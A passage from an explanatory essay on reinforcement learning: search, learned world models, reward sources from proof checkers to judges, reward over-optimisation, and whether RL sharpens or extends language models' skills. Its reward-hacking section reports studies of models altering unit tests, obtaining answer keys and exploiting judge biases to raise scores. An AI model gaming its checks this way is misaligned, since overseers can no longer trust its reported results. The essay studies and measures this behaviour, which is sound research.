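where $\pi_{\text{human}}$ is an imitation of human players, $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly human habits count. This has the same form as the penalty that keeps a language model near its base model during RL. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of the agent averaged higher scores than anyone else who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero, which also negotiates in English, then played 40 games in an online league later that year, scoring more than twice the average of its human opponents.

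Language is a convention of this kind. If copies of a system started with no human text and rewarded each other for successful communication, they could develop an efficient code that nobody else understands. A system therefore needs some imitation to produce ideas that people can read and use, however good its search is. Proofs depend less on human habits, because a checker accepts a valid proof whatever its style.

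### Learned models and mistakes that can't be undone

Text meets one of the conditions that make Go easy to search. Wei and colleagues note that adding a given step to a text always produces the same new text, so a search can return to any earlier point and continue differently. But this simulates only the text. Writing "the alloy is stronger than steel" doesn't show whether it is. In formal mathematics, a checker can determine whether the text is correct. For most other subjects, the system needs an experiment or a simulator of what the text describes.

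Real-world experiments are slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days during the shorter of its training runs. A laboratory would need more than 13,000 years to do that many one-day experiments one after another. A learned world model, which is a network that predicts the result of an action, can replace some of these experiments, as it does in MuZero and the Dreamer agents.

Errors in a learned model add up. If it predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils what follows, a forecast of 50 steps is right about 61 per cent of the time and one of 200 steps about 13 per cent. Search makes this worse, since it looks for actions with unusually good predicted results, and some of those predictions are good only because the model is wrong. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of the video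 game Doom, and it found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing. The trick didn't work in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random left the agent with fewer errors to exploit.

MuZero limits the problem by constantly returning to the real game, which corrects the model wherever the search has led the program astray. Someone searching for a new alloy can also test the model against reality, but only as fast as a laboratory can run the experiments. These tests are most needed for the most novel ideas, because a model has the least data about things unlike anything people have tried.

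Some real actions also can't be undone. A Go program can lose millions of games and set up the board again, but no one can restore a deleted archive that had no copy or revive a patient killed by a fatal dose. Suppose a learner needs 10,000 trials to find something good, and each trial has one chance in a thousand of ending the project. Its chance of completing all the trials is about one in 22,000. People deal with this by trying things first in simulations, on small samples or on animals, which again raises the question of how well the substitute matches the real thing.

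### Is exploration still the main problem?

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed believe that no substitute for the real world will ever match it well enough. They left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time from its own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they present their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can hold only approximations of it and has to keep updating them. They consider synthetic data (training data that a program generates) "a big mistake".

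The hypothesis is hard to deny, because the world contains many agents as complex as the one trying to understand it. But the conclusion about synthetic data doesn't follow for every subject. A simulator is useful if it captures the part of the world that matters for a problem. All of AlphaGo Zero's training games were synthetic, and Molfetta and colleagues improved a model's mathematics with synthetic records of board games. A proof that a sound checker accepts today will still be valid next year. Sutton and Javed's argument is much stronger for subjects such as medicine or markets, where the simulator leaves out things that turn out to matter and the facts may change.

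David Silver, another of Sutton's former students, has also made RL the centre of his company, Ineffable Intelligence, which pursues learning without human data. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised 1.1 billion dollars in April 2026 at a valuation of 5 billion. Its stated goal is superintelligence. Three of the six cofounders it added in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which is an awkward precedent because it depended on human games to explore. The Dota program and DreamerV3 are more encouraging, but people supplied both with intermediate rewards, and both could practise in a fast and exact simulator. Outside games, Ineffable Intelligence will need replacements for those rewards and simulators.

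Other researchers think that pretraining has already solved most of the exploration problem. Shunyu Yao, then at OpenAI, argued in *The Second Half* (2025) that RL researchers had spent decades improving algorithms and environments when the missing ingredient was prior knowledge. Earlier attempts to train agents to use computers with RL had largely failed. Language models made such agents practical because the models had already learned what a web page or a search box was for.

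DeepSeek's results support this to some extent. It first tried RL on models with seven billion and 16 billion parameters, which didn't improve meaningfully on a mathematics competition, while base models with 32 billion or more improved greatly. But size isn't the whole explanation, because a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3 per cent on that competition after RL, against 7.9 per cent for a version trained to follow instructions. RL seems to need a model that already succeeds sometimes, and pretraining can provide one.

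Whether a search can find a new idea depends on how likely the model is to propose each step. A new proof may consist entirely of steps that an expert would consider, in a combination nobody has tried. If a model gives each of those steps a probability of 0.1, a search with a good check on partial work can find the proof. If the decisive step has a probability of $10^{-20}$, the search will in practice never sample it, and a better check won't help. Results from Go don't show how often such steps occur, because a Go program can list all of the roughly 250 legal moves and try even the strangest. Nobody has a list of the possible next steps in mathematics or chemistry, so a search there can test only what the model proposes.

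## Where the reward comes from outside games

A search needs a score to test what a model proposes. In Go, the rules determine who has won with very little computation, and a program can't score a win without actually winning. Outside games, people have to build the test themselves. Some of these tests are nearly as strict as the rules of Go, while others are rough estimates of what a reader will like.

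### From proof checkers to laboratories

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to the rules of a game, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from what came before. It needs no answer key, so it can approve a proof that nobody has found before. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a checker. At one second each, checking that many proofs would take three years on one processor, or a little over a day on a thousand. But a checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving, so a system rewarded only for valid proofs could keep producing pointless theorems. It also can't determine whether a theorem's formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

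Many mathematics problems used for RL come with only a final answer, which a program compares with the model's. The comparison takes very little compute, but as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes, such rewards typically ignore the intermediate steps, and the program sometimes misreads the answer. A bad argument that ends in the right number gets full reward, and on a yes-or-no question a random guess gets it half the time. The method also requires a known answer, so it can't check a solution to an open problem, although the skill a model learns from solved problems may carry over to unsolved ones.

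Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and check the results. They don't check which method the code uses, so a correct program passes even if its algorithm is new. They miss mistakes on inputs they don't cover. The tests often take seconds, but an agent may need much longer to write and debug the code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) allowed agents 15 minutes per task, and at that pace one machine can make about a hundred attempts a day.

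Medical advice and essays have no unit tests. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the patient when to see a doctor", and have a second language model, the judge, grade each answer against it. Grading an answer typically takes seconds and costs between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, depending on the judge's size. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with 27 billion parameters to grade a model with four billion during training. A rubric leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, and the judge has biases, such as giving higher marks to long or flattering answers.

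A reward model requires no written criteria. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a network to predict which one a person would prefer. The network's output then serves as the reward. The human labour is the expensive part. If each comparison takes three minutes and the work pays 20 dollars an hour, 100,000 comparisons cost 100,000 dollars. Once the network is trained, scoring an attempt takes a fraction of a second. A reward model measures how closely an answer resembles those that people preferred, so it misses errors that they overlooked.

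Finally, one can try the idea out and measure what happens. Pulling an alloy until it breaks measures its strength regardless of anyone's opinion of the recipe, though it won't show whether the alloy rusts. Physical tests can cost far more than automatic scoring. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on about 15,000 automatically scored attempts in 4.2 hours on one graphics processor. If the processor rents for three dollars an hour, each attempt cost less than a tenth of a cent. If making and testing an alloy cost 100 dollars, the same number of attempts would cost 1.5 million dollars.

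Some measurements are also dangerous to collect. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports on a panel where the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an RL system steer the protons in CERN's collider. One bad mistake would melt the beam pipe. Her colleague Kyle Cranmer said that RL should work well where experiments are fast and essentially free. David Silver, also on the panel, agreed that it should be used where a system can learn from small mistakes.

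### When the score rises and quality falls

All of these scores can differ from what people want, and training widens the difference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

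The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of $d$, the distance the policy has moved from its starting point:

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. For best-of-N sampling, $d^2$ equals $\log N-(N-1)/N$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Choosing the answer the proxy scores highest out of 148 then improves the gold score by 1.00, the most possible. Choosing from 1,000 answers improves it by 0.95, and choosing from 60,000 improves it by only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully at 60,000.

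Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not improve the best gold score at a given distance from that policy. It had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

This happens partly because choosing the highest score also selects for errors, as a search inside a learned world model does. If an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions of equal spread, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points above average in quality. But this effect would only slow the improvement, and Gao and colleagues point out that a fall in quality requires another cause. A likely one is that the proxy makes larger errors on answers unlike those it learned from, and optimisation moves the policy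 towards such answers.

How far one can safely go depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the average gain in quality $\Delta$ obeys

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the limit on $d^2$, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for people, the predicted growth with $M$ fitted the results closely. It is very slow growth: going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent.

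A badly chosen reward can quickly ruin a model. Sahoo and Shenk deliberately rewarded a model for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, then tested it on yes-or-no legal questions. Its reward rose steadily while its accuracy fell from 50 to 7 per cent, because it had mostly stopped answering. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the reward for length encouraged the model to keep writing until the 256-token limit cut it off before that line. The few answers it still gave were no less accurate than before.

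Wang and colleagues planted a subtler flaw in the judge, a bonus for answers that contained self-praise. Ordinary training with rubrics raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus, the score fell to 36.1. In two of the eight combinations of task and flaw they tried, the model never exploited the flaw, possibly because its attempts too rarely included the behaviour that earned the bonus. Training can reinforce only what the model happens to try, whether that is a good idea or a way to exploit the judge.

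Researchers call this reward hacking, and it also happens with unit tests and other automatic checks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models in the organisation's own evaluations raised their scores by altering the tests or by getting hold of the answers used to check them. Thaman gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts, and found exploits in 0 to 13.9 per cent of runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base model but was then trained mainly on examples, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This suggests that RL increases reward hacking but doesn't prove it, because the two models also differ in other ways. Closing off the shortcuts removed 88 per cent of the exploits without reducing the number of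 tasks solved.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models do this more often. Models do seem to cheat more on harder tasks, since some that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks did so more on harder versions. This is worrying for training models on unsolved problems. Suppose that on each attempt a model has one chance in a million of solving a problem and one in a thousand of fooling the test. Then it is rewarded for fooling the test about a thousand times for every time it solves the problem, and training mostly makes it better at fooling the test. A search that keeps the highest-scoring attempt has the same problem.

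### Good ideas that look bad

Over-optimisation rewards bad answers, but a judge can also fail to reward good ones. Suppose that 99 of every hundred strange-looking ideas are bad. A reward model that marks down all hundred is right 99 per cent of the time, so its developers will probably be satisfied with it, even though it rejects the one idea that mattered. Ratings from commentators who first took move 37 for a mistake would have trained a reward model to make this kind of error.

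RL then makes the idea rarer. Under the formula for RL with a penalty, an answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty. If that weight is 0.1 and the judge scores the strange idea one point below the conventional one, the strange idea becomes about 22,000 times rarer relative to the conventional one. More preference data may not help either. In the setting Aouad and colleagues analyse, comparisons carry no information about an answer that nobody has compared. Real reward models generalise from similar answers, so this is too pessimistic for most answers, but it is close to the truth for an idea with nothing similar in the data.

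Silver and Sutton conclude that human judgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on a system's performance, because the system can't discover strategies that its raters underestimate. But this limit depends on what raters can recognise, and people often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Most people can tell a good joke from a bad one, for example, even if they couldn't write a good one themselves. A policy trained on human preferences may therefore become better than its raters at producing ideas, as long as they can recognise those ideas as good.

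The timing of the judgement also matters. By the end of the game, people could see what move 37 had achieved. Silver and Sutton distinguish between an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it and a person who judges it after eating the cake. The second person's opinion depends on how the recipe turned out.

### How much one verdict can teach

A perfectly accurate reward may still carry very little information. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution to a problem and learns only whether it passed. If it passes with probability $p$, the verdict carries on average

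$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit when $p$ is one half, which is the maximum, and 0.08 bits when $p$ is one in a hundred. If the model instead learns to imitate a written solution of the same length, it gets a signal at every token. At three bits per token, that makes up to 30,000 bits, or about 370,000 times as much as the verdict on a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts.

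The figure of three bits comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he estimates that a token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about three for most of it. He estimates that RL provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning, and less than one bit per million on tasks that take an agent a million tokens. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives totals for whole training runs. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

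These figures are upper limits. *sft v rl* (2025) proves that, in a toy problem with a single correct symbol, $K$ attempts at the same problem together carry at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits, because many of the verdicts are redundant. For 32 attempts that is about five bits, which would reduce the 320,000 to about 50,000.

Yet RL works, often after very few training steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is because most of the information in a text concerns things like word choice, which hardly matter for solving the problem, whereas the verdict in RL is entirely about success. Ord also concedes that some information has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. He suspects that the shortage of information limits RL's breadth, so that it makes models much better at the tasks they train on but improves other abilities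 less than pretraining did.

The essay also argues that the number of bits isn't what matters, because training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives a signal at every token but works less well than RL. This argument is weaker than it looks. As *sft v rl* points out, a model that finds its successes by sampling still gains at most about one bit of information per attempt, since it generated the text itself.

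Better evidence comes from experiments that limit how much a model can change. Thinking Machines trained small add-ons to a network's weights and left the original weights alone. On mathematics problems, RL with the smallest add-ons worked as well as RL on all the weights, as one would expect if RL gives the model little new information to store. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports results close to those of full training from updates that often take up less than a kilobyte. This worked only with RL and on large models. A very small update can apparently be enough when the model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

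In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that this makes RL dependent on a decent success rate, which self-play provides by matching equal players. The researcher Rishabh Agarwal, whom *sft v rl* cites, objects that a rare success should count for more than a common one. A one-in-a-million success does carry more information, about 20 bits, but the model needs a million attempts on average to get it, so the average information per attempt is still tiny.

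The one-bit limit applies only when the learner gets just a single pass-or-fail verdict. Checking each step or giving partial credit can provide more information, if the marks are reliable. AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses and also from its search, which provided target probabilities for every move.

Imitation provides the 30,000 bits only if somebody has already written the solution down. Otherwise, the model can still learn related skills from existing text, but the only direct evidence about the new solution comes from testing it. The 20 bits from a one-in-a-million success may then be worth a million attempts, if that many are feasible and a wrong solution is unlikely to pass the test.

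### Grounding rewards in measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to get most of their rewards from such real-world tests. They call a reward grounded if it measures the consequences of an action, and contrast it with an expert's judgement made before the consequences are known. A health assistant could use a person's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, a language tutor could use exam results, and a system working on global warming could use the level of carbon dioxide. Someone who reports that a headache has gone also provides a grounded reward, because the report describes an effect of the action.

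A system that pursued one fixed measurement would be of little use to people with different goals. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measurements to suit the user. If someone wants to get fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user occasionally says how satisfied they are, and the system uses this feedback to adjust the network. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning from experience.

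A system can also game measurements. A tutor rewarded for exam results can drill its pupil on past papers without teaching much Spanish. A system that designs materials in a simulator can exploit errors in the simulator, as the agent that learned inside a copy of Doom did. Grounding the reward in measurements removes the rater's prejudice against strange ideas, but somebody still has to choose what to measure and may choose badly. The network that combines the measurements is also a learned proxy, so it is open to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

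Silver and Sutton reply that people can correct the reward as they go. Managers change a target when they see employees gaming it, and a system could likewise change its reward function when people show concern. In the thought experiment about a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, the reward would change long before the machine used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton admit that such corrections are not guaranteed to work, just as they aren't with people.

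The reply is convincing where the harm is visible and builds up slowly. For example, a Spanish student who passes every test but can't order a coffee will complain. The reply is weaker where the user can't tell that anything is wrong, because for a system that also learns from user satisfaction, pleasing the user may be easier than helping. Correction also takes time, and an outcome such as a patient's ten-year survival may be known only long after the system has learned the wrong behaviour. Developers can use a quicker measurement instead, such as blood pressure, but then they are relying on a proxy again.

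Another objection is that the proposal undervalues what an experiment reveals besides its score. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* argues that experience is broader than reward and that people learn much of what they know from others through language. A failed alloy test can produce a record of how the metal stretched and where it cracked, which may suggest what to try next. A learner that receives only "too weak" gets none of this information. A language model can use the record to make its next proposal, and developers can train it to predict such records, which again gives it a training signal at every token, this time about the metal.

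## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained language model

Reinforcement learning (RL) on pass-or-fail verdicts has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, even though such verdicts carry little information. Some researchers think RL mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already have found in a few hundred attempts, an effect they call sharpening. Others think it can also teach skills the model lacked. If RL only sharpens, it won't take a model much further from human text than repeated sampling would.

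### One training update

Most of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, and a verifier gives each one a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A program then turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. In simplified form, training changes the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

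$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

which makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. (Full versions also limit how much a single update can change the policy.)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two correct answers each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution also becomes more likely, just as a win made all of the winner's moves more likely in AlphaGo's self-play. If only one of the eight attempts is correct, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

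If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most often on the problems the model could learn most from. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, about one in 125 groups of eight contains a success. If the chance is one in a million, about one in 125,000 groups does.

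The objective allows much larger changes. Under the earlier formula for the best policy with a penalty, a penalty weight of 0.05 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance would become almost certain. But training approaches that policy only through the attempts the model makes, and the model almost never produces such an unlikely answer.

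Sampling also favours common methods over rare ones that work equally well. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 30 per cent of its attempts and by another in 1 per cent. Each success has the same advantage, but the first method receives thirty times as much reinforcement in total because it is sampled more often. As the first method becomes more common, it can displace the second.

### More reliable on fewer problems

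Yue and colleagues looked for such losses by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after RL. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For larger $k$, they sampled $n$ answers to a problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

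The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong.

The mathematics experiments used Qwen and Llama models with between seven and 32 billion parameters, all trained with RL directly after pretraining. Other experiments covered programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models were well ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics and science benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.

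Yue and colleagues also trained their own model, running GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and eight attempts at each. The table shows its scores as percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
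| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 steps of RL, the model was about four times as likely as before to solve a training problem on its first attempt, but it could solve slightly fewer of the training problems when given 256 attempts at each. On new problems, the last 150 steps raised the share solved on the first attempt (pass@1) by about one percentage point and lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) by nearly three. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results.

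A base model and its RL-trained version mostly solved the same problems. Of thirty problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming tasks, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

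Training can easily make a model unlikely to solve a problem it could solve before. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, using a method it rarely tries. It then has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. But if training samples eight attempts at a time, 92 per cent of those groups will contain no success, while training on other problems keeps rewarding other methods. If this lowers the model's success rate to one in ten thousand, its chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts falls to about 2.5 per cent. Lost variety explains only part of the decline, since raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap.

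Sharpening still matters a great deal when a task has many parts. If a project has ten subproblems and no check until the end, and RL raises the chance of solving each from 10 to 42 per cent, the average number of attempts needed to complete it falls from ten billion to about 6,000. Someone who tested only the subproblems would call this sharpening, but in practice only the trained model can do the project.

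Yue and colleagues found a different result when they tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts. So imitation can extend the range of problems a model can solve if a stronger model can already solve them, but the strongest model has no stronger one to imitate. The result also leaves open how R1 acquired its methods, since R1 had itself been trained with RL.

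### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts an answer as correct however the model arrived at it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one right. A base model that reasons badly but varies its answers could therefore look very capable given hundreds of attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer, is also correct. A smaller language model checked each chain of thought several times. By ordinary pass@k, a base model with 32 billion parameters caught up with its RL-trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. By the stricter measure, the trained model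 stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on easier tests, and RL brought no improvement on the benchmark that also includes physics.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning. They chose problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, where lucky guesses should matter most. On school mathematics, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. For the AIME, they first removed problems that were easy to guess. The base model had solved seven of the hard problems that remained, and its reasoning was sound in five of the six clear cases, compared with four out of six for the trained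 model. Base models also caught up in programming, which is further evidence against luck because a wrong program rarely passes every test.

These checks show that base models sometimes find real solutions to hard problems, but six or seven AIME problems are too few to show how often. Wen and colleagues covered far more answers but used a model to judge them. They count incomplete reasoning as incorrect, so a base model that skips steps would lose credit even when it has the right idea. Luck probably explains some of the base models' recovery on the AIME, but is unlikely to explain all of their recovery across mathematics and programming.

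Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a fifth of the attempts use sound reasoning, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which succeeds 10 per cent of the time. In a large group of attempts, the average advantage is then about +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. This explains how a model's arguments can get better even when nobody grades them. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings, because sound reasoning has to appear in some attempts before training can favour it.

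Wen and colleagues repeated a published training run and looked separately at the problems that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. The share of correct answers on these problems also rose, but more slowly than on the rest. Training therefore helped with problems that a modest amount of sampling missed, though the base model might still have solved many of them in a thousand attempts.

### Learning to combine skills

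Better evidence for new skills comes from experiments where researchers decide in advance what the model knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught a model functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately and withheld every example of $f(g(x))$. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reports that the model then learned through RL to combine the functions and could use this ability in new settings. This is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, although the model is told which functions to combine.

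Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A solution such as $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ divides the work evenly between two halves, while $a-b\times(c+d)$ nests one step inside another. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using arrangements absent from their training. They learned the evenly divided arrangements first and remained unreliable on those nested on the right.

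*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Models trained by RL on these pairs were better at chains of three problems than models trained on single problems. Accuracy rose from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with four billion parameters and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the skills separately may not teach a model to combine them.

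The gains in *Composition-RL* show that RL on shorter combinations helps with longer ones. They don't show that RL can create the ability to combine, since the models already solved many of the three-part chains without training on pairs, but the help with longer combinations could matter more. Suppose a model can carry out each operation, but correctly passes a result from one to the next only 1 per cent of the time. A problem with four operations has three such joins, so the model solves it once in a million attempts, which is too rarely for RL to learn from. A problem with two operations has one join, so about one in thirteen groups of eight attempts contains a success. If RL on these problems raises the chance at each join to 90 per cent, the model will solve the four-part problem 73 per cent of the time. The easier problems will have taught it something that no practical amount of sampling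 from the original model would have produced.

### Changing when and how RL begins

Some researchers blame the loss of coverage on how developers have run RL so far. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, reports new reasoning patterns after unusually long training but acknowledges some loss in pass@k, according to Wen and colleagues. Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier runs covered a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. *AceReason-Nemotron*, another 2025 study that Wen and colleagues cite, found that RL improved pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. A wider range of problems may matter more than longer training. Longer training can't be enough by itself, because pass@256 kept falling as training continued in the run by Yue and colleagues.

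Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suspect that RL can lower pass@32 because developers usually train the model to imitate worked solutions first. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and ran RL directly on them. After only four billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2 to about 18 per cent and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first trained the copies to imitate one worked solution per problem, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

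Imitating worked solutions can't be the whole cause of the lost coverage, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had skipped that stage and still lost coverage. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal a loss that often appears only after a hundred or more. The results for the earliest copies leave out runs in which RL failed to improve the model, so success there depended partly on chance.

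The study by Bansal and colleagues also suggests how to prepare a model for RL. Direct RL worked less well on harder competition problems, and adding ten billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning increased the benefit of RL more than making the model four times as large did. A model that imitated about 23 different solutions per problem instead of one beat direct RL at eight and 32 attempts, without any RL.

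Cai and colleagues used a small amount of imitation to help a model learn from problems that it would otherwise learn nothing from. They first gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem. A teacher model then wrote solutions to ten problems that the model had barely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it. Cai and colleagues trained the model to imitate these twenty solutions, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on a mixture of problems chosen so that some attempts would succeed. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models with seven or eight billion parameters.

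The trained models' average pass@256 on three mathematics tests was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', while ordinary RL lowered the base models' average by 0.5 points. Base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases, counting each model's results separately. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed to solve about 38 that the base models had solved.

The teacher's solutions bring in methods from outside the model, so this is evidence for combining imitation with RL but doesn't show what RL could have found alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. The model that Wen and colleagues trusted to check AIME reasoning solved only 16.7 per cent of the 2024 AIME here, even with 256 attempts. Its answers may have been cut off or wrongly formatted, and part of the improvement may come from learning to complete and format them correctly.

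### Problems that need a different strategy

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built *OMEGA*, a mathematics test based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about a thousand problems at a time, then tested it on harder versions of the same problems, on problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, and on problems where the practised method becomes hopeless but a different one works.

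RL often helped a lot on harder versions. In one family of logic puzzles, it raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on puzzles as hard as those in training and by 53 points on harder ones. It helped much less on problems that combined skills. Practice raised the model's accuracy by nearly 70 points on a problem about rotating polygons and from 6 to 22 per cent on one about matching patterns, but accuracy on most combined problems hardly changed. Accuracy rose by 7.5 and 15 points for the two best pairs of skills, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the gain.

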